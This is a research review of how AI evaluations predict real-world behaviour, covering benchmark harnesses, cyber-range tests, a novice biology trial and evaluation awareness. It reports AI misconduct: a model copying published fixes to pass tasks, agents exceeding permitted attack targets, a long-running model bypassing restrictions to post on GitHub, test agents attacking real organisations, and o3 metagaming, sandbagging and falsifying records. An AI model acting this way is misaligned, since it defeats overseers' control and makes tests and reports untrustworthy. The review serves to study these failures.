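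*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a cleaner test, which changed only the harness setting on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The largest change for a single model was 26.7 percentage points, but that is only 4 of the 15 tasks, so luck could explain part of it. The same harness came last for all three models, which is better evidence of a real effect.

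By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of harness affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models. The study first repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The leading open-weight models already solve over 95% of the remaining tasks, so a better harness can't raise their scores much. Some of the larger effects in other studies may also come from faulty tasks that one harness happens to handle better.

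A harness can also raise a score without making the model better at the work. While preparing the new version, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Whether a test should include internet access depends on what it is meant to measure. A company's programmers may be free to look up existing fixes, but a score that includes copied fixes is poor evidence of how well the model would handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

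The choice of harness may also change how models rank against each other, if it affects some models' scores more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, on a scale where values near 1 mean close agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on the scientific tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, but only 0.15 on a benchmark of website tasks. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. The paper recommends testing with several harnesses when the purpose is to compare models. An evaluator testing one finished product can treat its harness as part of what the test measures.

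An evaluator testing for a dangerous capability needs to find the most a model can do. This requires the best harness available, not just the common harness or the product's own, and even the best one may not close the elicitation gap.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Safeguards, such as filters and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, are also part of the system. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test a model with and without these safeguards and report both results.

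The test without safeguards estimates how much harm someone could do after getting around the protections or stealing the model. The test with safeguards estimates what a person could do through the product as the company offers it. Both can miss something, because evaluators may fail to bring out an ability or to find the attack that works. The two results together suggest different decisions:

| | Released version reliably refuses | Released version often complies |
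|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | May be safe to release now, but the company needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | May be safe behind a restricted service, if the company protects the model from theft and tests the safeguards hard | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

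Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models almost never refused. Then they had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10% to 15%.

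If a score of 60% on the chemistry questions were too dangerous, o1 might still be acceptable through a restricted service, while GPT-4o would need better safeguards first. If the limit were 80%, both could be acceptable for now. The example shows how the two results work together, but it is weak evidence of how safe these models were, because nobody had established either limit and a compliance rate of 10% to 15% represents only four to six replies.

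When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, few gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1, while Anthropic mainly reported results without safeguards and Google results with them. Outside evaluators mostly tested the released versions, possibly because companies didn't give them anything else. The proposal would require companies to give approved government bodies the detailed results and to tell the public at least whether a model had crossed each threshold.

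One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't help with a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal test still shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. This is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker reason to delay a harmless model that does poorly on it.

The proposal mainly concerns people who misuse a model, but testing without safeguards can also reveal what a model tries to do by itself. When it announced Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The 48% figure measures Sol's propensity under unusually hard conditions, so customers shouldn't expect anything like that rate. OpenAI's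 description says that Sol ran without safeguards but doesn't say the same of Astra, and the comparison is fair only if both did.

### Can model-level tests support claims about deployed systems?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, extend the argument about surroundings to "alignment", or whether a system behaves as its users and developers intend. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

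$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including its users, their tasks and who supervises the system. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. A test of the model alone gives both clinics the same score, so it can't show that they will handle patients differently.

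Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of evidence: the model itself, its responses to fixed inputs, its conduct over a whole interaction, and the deployed system. They want researchers to state which level each claim about alignment concerns. To see which levels existing benchmarks cover, two trained coders scored 11 benchmarks, and later 5 more, on eight features of interaction. None of the 16 measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. τ-bench earned partial credit for letting users steer how the model works, and the others earned none. Even WildBench, which draws its tasks from over a million real conversations, grades only a single response to each task.

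In a second study, the researchers gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of standing instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Coders who didn't know which instructions the model had received scored each answer from 0 to 2. These are the average scores for helping the user check the answer, on the 12 questions that left out something important:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Told to ask for missing details | Told to propose a plan first | Told to help the user check |
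|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Llama scored best as a plain chatbot, but Claude was far ahead when the instructions asked for help with checking. The same instructions did not change GPT-4o's average. A developer who chose a model by its score as a plain chatbot could choose the wrong one for a product with different instructions.

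This is a small study, with each average based on 12 questions. The researchers changed only the standing instructions, not the tools or memory, and no real users took part. GPT-4o is also much older than Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may follow instructions better. Since model-level tests can measure how well a model follows instructions, they might have predicted some of the differences in the table, but the researchers didn't check.

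The audit shows what the benchmarks leave out, but a benchmark can still predict something it doesn't measure, as visual puzzles did for bug fixing. The coders' list of features came largely from research on how people interact with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different list would have produced a different audit. They also claim that evidence from a lower level gives only an upper bound on what a deployed system will do, but in their own table Claude scored much higher with the right instructions than as a plain chatbot.

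They are right that a model's score isn't enough to establish how a product will behave, but they don't measure how well it predicts that behavior. To measure this, someone would have to compare the scores with results from actual use or end-to-end trials.

### Why developers still need to test the model

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only tests of models and their responses are cheap and standard enough to compare companies. They reply that researchers have gained this convenience by accepting less relevant evidence, and they propose testing models with a fixed set of harnesses. They don't want to abandon model-level tests. Another reason to keep these tests is that one model may serve thousands of products, many of which don't exist when the developer releases it. The developer can't test those products, but a dangerous ability in the model could affect all of them.

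A test of a complete product can also go out of date quickly. Three SWE-bench entries listed with the same harness and the same model solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks on different dates. After ARC Prize tested Sol, OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled the model's score on the public games. An evaluator who approved either system on its first result would have approved a weaker system than people could later use.

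If evaluators test a model without safeguards and with the strongest harness they can build, the result applies to more future products. If the model still can't do something dangerous, most products built on it probably can't either, unless someone finds a much better way to use it. The propensity to misbehave doesn't carry over in the same way. A low rate of misconduct in one product is weak evidence about another, because a new harness can make misconduct more or less common.

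The aviation example allows for this division of work, because the regulator certifies engines as well as whole aircraft. A general-purpose model lacks an engine's narrow job and known limits, but its developer could still publish facts that companies need for their own hazard analysis. The developer could report how reliably the model follows a company's instructions, how often text on a web page diverts it from its task, and how much those figures vary between harnesses. A bank could use these figures to decide how strict its payment guard should be, but it would still have to test its own chatbot and retest it after giving it a new tool.

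## Do realistic trials of complete systems predict real use better than benchmarks?

A bank that tests its chatbot on copies of real invoices, with the payment guard switched on, is running a small trial of a complete system. Evaluators have run much larger trials, with simulated company networks, a biology laboratory, and professional programmers and researchers. Such trials cost more than benchmarks, so they are worth running only if they reveal something that scores on separate skills don't. We can expect them to, for a simple mathematical reason.

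### From single steps to a finished job

Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 32 steps, and an AI agent has a 95% chance of success at each one. If the steps are independent and any failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{32}\approx 0.19$$

An evaluator who tested the steps separately would see the agent succeed 95% of the time, but the agent would fail at the whole job four times out of five. If its success rate per step rose to 98%, a change hardly noticeable on a benchmark, its chance of finishing the job would rise from 19% to 52%.

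In practice an agent can often try again. If *p* is the chance of success at each attempt, *f* is the share of failures that end the attack, and the agent can repeat the rest as often as it likes, it gets through a step with probability

$$s=\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

and finishes the whole attack with probability *s*³². The table shows how much the result depends on what a mistake costs.

| Success rate per attempt | Every failure is final | One failure in five is final | No failure is final, up to three attempts per step |
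|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 21% | 77% |
| 95% | 19% | 72% | over 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 94% | over 99% |

To forecast whether an attack will work, an evaluator needs to know how often the agent can recover from a mistake, as well as how skilled it is. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts and gets three attempts at each step will complete a multi-step attack far more often than one that succeeds on 95% and gets only one. A security team that notices a failed login and disconnects the intruder prevents it from trying again.

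Retries also don't help an agent that lacks a necessary skill. Suppose an agent always completes the first 31 of 32 steps but can do the last one on only 19% of networks, however often it tries. Its average success rate per step is over 97%, but it finishes the whole task on only 19% of networks.

*CyScenarioBench*, from the security firm Irregular, describes AI agents that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks therefore underestimate the risk. But if the agents' weakness is in combining skills, such tests would seem to overestimate it. The tests could still underestimate the risk because an agent with many chances to retry may finish a job despite mediocre scores on the individual tasks.

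### "The Last Ones"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack called "The Last Ones" to test whether agents can combine such skills. The agent starts with access to a company network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), evaluators group the steps into nine milestones and give each run up to 100 million tokens, which leaves plenty of room for retries. Software condenses the record of a long run so that the agent can continue.

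AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in spring 2026. Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

The average number of steps completed makes the models seem to finish more often than they do. If the steps came in a fixed order, were equally hard and gave no chance to recover from a failure, an agent that averaged 16 steps would have about a 95% chance of passing each step and would finish about 22% of its runs. One that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46%. Both models finished less often than that. With only ten runs each, this could be bad luck (an agent with a 22% chance of finishing would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time), but we would also expect it if a few steps are much harder than the others.

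AISI also tests models on self-contained hacking problems that each involve one or a few skills. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for the six longest, which take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once the evaluators lifted a limit on how much text it could process. On these problems, the two models look equally good and nearly perfect. But GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in only 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. Perfect scores on long single problems therefore don't guarantee success at a whole attack, though ten runs are too few to show that Mythos is better.

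A test of a complete job can also fail to reveal a model's skills. In AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", the target includes industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network, so, as AISI acknowledges, its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished 3 of 10 runs. An evaluator could have tested the later steps separately by starting some runs beyond the point where the first version got stuck.

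Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, and neither penalized an agent for actions that would set off an alarm, so hardly any failure was final in the terms of the table above. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems that it already had access to.

### "Zero Energy"

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported results from a harder simulation, "Zero Energy". It had spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional company with separate networks for its offices, its administrators and its secret research. The designers added protections such as encrypted internal traffic and software that looks for intruders on each machine. Unlike in "The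 Last Ones", they planted no route for the attacker to find.

The agent received only its goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator. It started without a username or password.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

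According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network. The agents formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this kind of research in its earlier simulations.

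Earlier tests gave little warning of such a sharp difference between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5, in a comparison reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Yet it failed every run of "Zero Energy". Tests of separate skills were an even poorer guide. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded at 100% of single network-attack tasks and Sol at 94%. That six-point gap could become large over a long chain of steps, but nobody could have used it to predict that one model would always succeed and the other never would. The newer simulation also required more original research than the older one or the single tasks.

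Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about how the model performs against this network. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a model with a success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The result is much weaker evidence about networks in general, because every run attacked the same one. A hundred more runs would make the estimate for "Zero Energy" more precise but wouldn't show how the model would do against a different company.

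The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". An attacker could give the model better software, a larger budget or help from a human expert, any of which might improve the results. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that AISI ran every test without internet access, so the agents could not look anything up. AISI also takes the agents' unexpected research as a sign that they can do more than it saw.

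Other features of the test made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI disabled the safeguards that stop the public versions of the models from helping with attacks.
- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the intrusion.
- The evaluators had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
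- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network.

The last of these matters most for interpreting the result. AISI had meant to test whether a model could get in from outside, but the mistake started every run, in effect, inside. The result is a lower bound on what the models can do once inside, but AISI can't say whether they would have got in. It plans to test the two starting positions separately.

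The missing security team is nearly as important. Irregular tested how well models avoid detection, and Astra scored 52% to Sol's 51%. If that measure is sound, the new model improved greatly at breaking in but hardly at all at hiding. "Zero Energy" rewarded only breaking in. Irregular also found that Astra could not break into "fully hardened targets", while AISI describes "Zero Energy" as hardened. The two organisations probably mean different things by the word, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge what Astra can do.

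The NCSC is similarly cautious about the result. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies by themselves. His forecast about real use relies as much on the NCSC's knowledge of how companies protect themselves as on AISI's test.

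### Novices in a laboratory

When assessing whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, the complete system includes the person, because a beginner may be unable to follow even perfect instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to carry out tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

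The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no chatbots. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories can handle safely. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

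Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The beginners in the trial could use o3, but it didn't measurably help them finish the work, even though it had outscored experts on the written questions.

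Experts who forecast the trial's results also overestimated how much the chatbots would help. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the internet group would finish. The researchers had planned for an even larger effect, with rates of 40.4% and 18.8%.

Only nine people finished, too few to show whether the chatbots made a difference. The data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in completion to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

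The partial results suggest that the chatbot helped somewhat. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model that pools all the tasks, access to a chatbot multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

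Like the agent that is good at most steps and bad at one, the chatbots gave useful instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the next task. Some participants may also have used the chatbots badly. About 40% never uploaded a photograph for the chatbot to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Beginners often can't recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, as an expert can, so a test in which experts write the questions may be a poor predictor of what beginners can get from a model.

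The trial also left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, which would make a real attempt harder. Participants had four hours of training with chatbots and could use them only during the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these models, although the researchers say the funders had no authority over the design.

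### Programmers and researchers at work

METR's early 2025 trial, the most widely discussed trial of AI in paid work, is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. The models were doing well on coding benchmarks at the time, so neither the benchmarks nor the programmers' expectations predicted the result.

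In February 2026, METR reported that the effect seemed to have reversed in a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks on which they thought it would help most. This probably made the benefit look too small. The first trial's finding was correct for early 2025 but misleading within a year, and wider use of AI had made the experiment harder to repeat.

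AI research is another field where success on well-defined tasks could lead people to expect too much. Agents have beaten human experts at tasks where a program can score each attempt, such as making a small language model train faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a vaguer task. They took the central questions of two research papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as a conference submission. The original papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers call this a "shadow evaluation".

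Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. They did all of the engineering, including reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and then spent days polishing weak negative results. They also used less than half of their model budget.

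The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This suggests that the missing skill was using criticism rather than producing it. A benchmark that measured reviewing and experimenting separately might have produced high scores for both.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their own collaborators, who study AI for a living, for forecasts. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance, which was reasonable. But nine of the eleven who answered were wrong about the reason for the result, because they expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors that they could not fix.

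Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Each grader had also already answered the question in a different way. A second test on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all of the same failures, so a single weak model or harness doesn't explain them. The researchers say they don't know how much of the work at AI companies is open-ended. If most of it consists of improving a number that a computer can check, the narrower benchmarks could better predict how soon AI will speed up that work.

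### What realism costs

Participants in the laboratory trial spent about 23,000 hours there, and the main result was based on nine people. Benchmarks can produce thousands of results overnight. A trial of a complete job therefore often gives only a rough estimate of what evaluators want to know, although the more precise results from a benchmark measure something else. Counting partial progress helps, as it did for Hong and colleagues, but evaluators then have to assume that people who get further in a trial would also be more likely to finish in real life.

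Delay is an equally serious problem. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but Hong and colleagues didn't publish it until February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 28th day of the trial, so some of the chatbots were out of date before the participants finished. A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait for an eight-week trial if its competitors won't. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. These testers often share a single connection to the model, which limits how much they can run.

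Hard tests are also expensive to make. One tester told Axios that a company had asked him to build a benchmark of serious, unpublished software flaws. To do so responsibly, he would have had to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the governments of Russia and North Korea. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. A hard test can also lose much of its value immediately, as happened when models solved "Zero Energy" the first time AISI used it.

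The most serious drawback of realistic trials is that they can harm people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached the systems of real organisations during tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar failure in its own cyber testing. Evaluators make a test more realistic by giving an agent powerful tools, an open internet connection and weaker safeguards, but each of these also makes an escape more dangerous. AISI ran "Zero Energy" without the internet, which was safer but less like the conditions a real attacker would face.

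### Checking trials against later events

In all of these studies, testing the complete job gave a different result from testing the separate skills. A simulated network resembles a company's network more than a list of hacking puzzles does, so there is good reason to expect it to predict real use better. But the studies compared benchmarks only with trials. None checked its results against independently measured later outcomes, so they don't show how well the trials predict real use.

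METR's work comes closest to real use, because the programmers were doing real work in their own projects. The first trial directly measured how AI affected that work, at least for those 16 people. The follow-up provides a rough check on whether that result predicted AI's later effect, and it did not, apparently because the tools and the people using them had changed.

Some evidence on hacking comes from real systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine British government organisations used leading models to search their published code for weaknesses. They recorded 407 findings, some of them critical, and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The models' strong scores on hacking tests therefore did correspond to a useful ability in real code. AISI's engineers also found real mistakes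 when they used several models to check the settings of a test copy of its research platform.

But the government teams weren't trying to test a forecast. They don't report how many weaknesses the models missed, and people checked and filtered the models' findings. The teams also concluded that many of the leading models did about equally well once the work was properly organised. If that is right, benchmark differences between models may matter less to defenders than how they use the models. The defenders also had the source code and its owners' cooperation, so their success is weak evidence of how well an attacker with neither would do.

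Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on many hacking benchmarks and that its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. This counts against anyone who predicted an immediate catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about the tests, which measured what the models could do with a willing operator and without safeguards. The public could use GPT-5.5 only with its safeguards in place, and criminals may need months to start using a new tool.

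Reports of attacks don't settle the question either. By December 2026, attackers had used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. To compare these attacks with a forecast, researchers would need to know which model the attackers used, how much of the work they did themselves, and how many other attempts failed. Victims seldom know this, and attackers don't publish it. The break-in at Hugging Face is better documented, and it shows that agents can attack a real company without a person directing them. But a single case can't show how often such attacks would succeed.

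Researchers cannot test forecasts about biological weapons by waiting for the outcome. At most, they can check whether a result repeats with other participants, other laboratories and newer models, and whether progress on single steps is associated with success at the whole process.

Hacking allows a more direct check, because companies already pay professionals to attack their networks and report what they find. AISI plans to track how well AI does in such authorised tests on real systems. Suppose AISI used results from its simulations to forecast which of 30 companies' networks an agent could take over, and the companies then let professionals run the agent on those networks under supervision. One attempt on each network would show more about how good the forecasts are than 30 more attempts on "Zero Energy".

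## Why do systems that pass their tests behave differently in use?

If an agent took over a network that AISI had forecast it couldn't, AISI's simulations could have been misleading for several reasons. The test runs may have ended before the agent had time to find a way in, or the agent may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently. The company might also have given it a tool or permission that it didn't have in the simulation. The same explanations apply when a model behaves well in testing and badly in use. Developers need to know which one is right, because a longer test won't help if the model can tell that it is being tested.

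### Tests that stop too early

OpenAI's tests missed failures in its model for long tasks, which can work by itself for very long periods. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. In its 20 July account, OpenAI explains that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

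In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model, a task that programmers compete on in public. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, but it followed the competition's instructions, which ask for a public submission on GitHub. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have kept it off GitHub, where earlier models had given up. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

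Some failures that a short test misses are still predictable from it. If *h*(*t*) is the rate at which an agent oversteps its limits after *t* hours of work, the chance that it does so at least once in a run of *T* hours is

$$P(T)=1-e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}$$

If an agent oversteps at a constant rate of once per 1,000 hours, a 100-hour run has a 9.5% chance of a failure, and an evaluator could work this out from a few thousand one-hour tests. If the agent instead never oversteps in its first hour but does so once per 100 hours after that, a ten-hour run has about a 9% chance of a failure, and one-hour tests would not reveal it, however many the evaluator ran.

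OpenAI's experience suggests that a model can become more likely to break its limits during a run. Its models got worse at remembering their instructions as runs went on, and training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. A persistent model also has time to try many ways around an obstacle, so an evaluator who stops it after half an hour may conclude that it respected the obstacle.

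OpenAI paused access, built tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reads a whole session rather than single actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is encouraging, but limited use by employees can't rule out rare failures, and the replays covered only failures OpenAI already knew about.

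The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting Claude Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, and that long tasks on a network were hard to test in so short a time.

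Chatbots can also fail late in a conversation. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argues that tests with a single prompt may not show how a model behaves in real situations, Business Standard reports. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

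That rule makes longer conversations harder to pass, just as extra attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. Evaluators should therefore compare models only on conversations of similar length.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested closed models and found that single-message attacks ranked them differently from attacks spread over several messages. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-message attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. If longer attacks only gave models more chances to fail, every model's failure rate would rise but the ranking would stay the same. Chance could reorder models with similar scores, but the result suggests that resisting a long conversation is partly a separate skill from resisting a single message.

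Longer tests don't always add much. Williams and colleagues gained little from simulating several turns of ordinary chat, perhaps because each prefix already contained the earlier part of a real conversation.

Anthropic's paper also criticises refusal rates, which can mislead at any length. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a high score, but a person in distress may need an empathetic reply and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful compliance.

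### When the model recognises the test

A model may be able to tell a test from real use without saying so. When it writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, researchers call this "verbalised" evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) defines a broader category, "metagaming", as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is being tested.

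Traditional tests are easy to recognise. In OpenAI's work on GPT-5.2, a detector flagged 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. But this doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in tests. Suppose, for simplicity, that the flags match what a model suspects, that it misbehaves at rate *s* when it suspects a test, and that it misbehaves at rate *u* when it doesn't. Then

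$$\text{rate in tests}\approx0.99\,s+0.01\,u$$

$$\text{rate in use}\approx0.054\,s+0.946\,u$$

If *s* and *u* are equal, the model misbehaves at the same rate in tests and in use, however easily it recognises tests. If it misbehaves once in 10,000 replies when it suspects a test and once in 1,000 when it doesn't, the rates are 1.1 per 10,000 in tests and 9.5 per 10,000 in use, so the tests understate the problem almost ninefold. Because the detector's figures are the same in both cases, researchers must test separately whether suspicion changes what a model does.

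Schoen and colleagues had earlier done this for OpenAI's o3 and found that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" influenced how often it misbehaved. The metagaming study traces where this reasoning came from. During the part of o3's training meant to make it more capable, which included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such remarks stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

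In one test, metagaming, or thinking about how a task is graded, rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think metagaming may simply help models earn reward in training. If so, other capable models may learn it too.

A model that metagames more doesn't always behave better. In one test, o3 answered a private survey about possible upgrades and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would refuse the upgrades if the answers looked too power-seeking. o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A model can also misbehave because it is trying to please its graders but is wrong about what they want.

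The next stage of o3's development, before its release, also gave mixed results. In a test of whether it would answer questions badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test of whether it would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether o3 improved on the second test because it had learned to behave well for good reasons or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the graders.

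Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. These figures count only reasoning that the models wrote down, and they come from different models, so they aren't comparable with each other or with the detector's 5.4%. A model that behaves well because it expects monitoring may behave worse when it thinks nobody keeps records, such as when handling a customer's confidential data.

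Models prone to metagaming can also look worse in tests than they are. Some OpenAI models, for example, respected warnings more often in real use than in tests.

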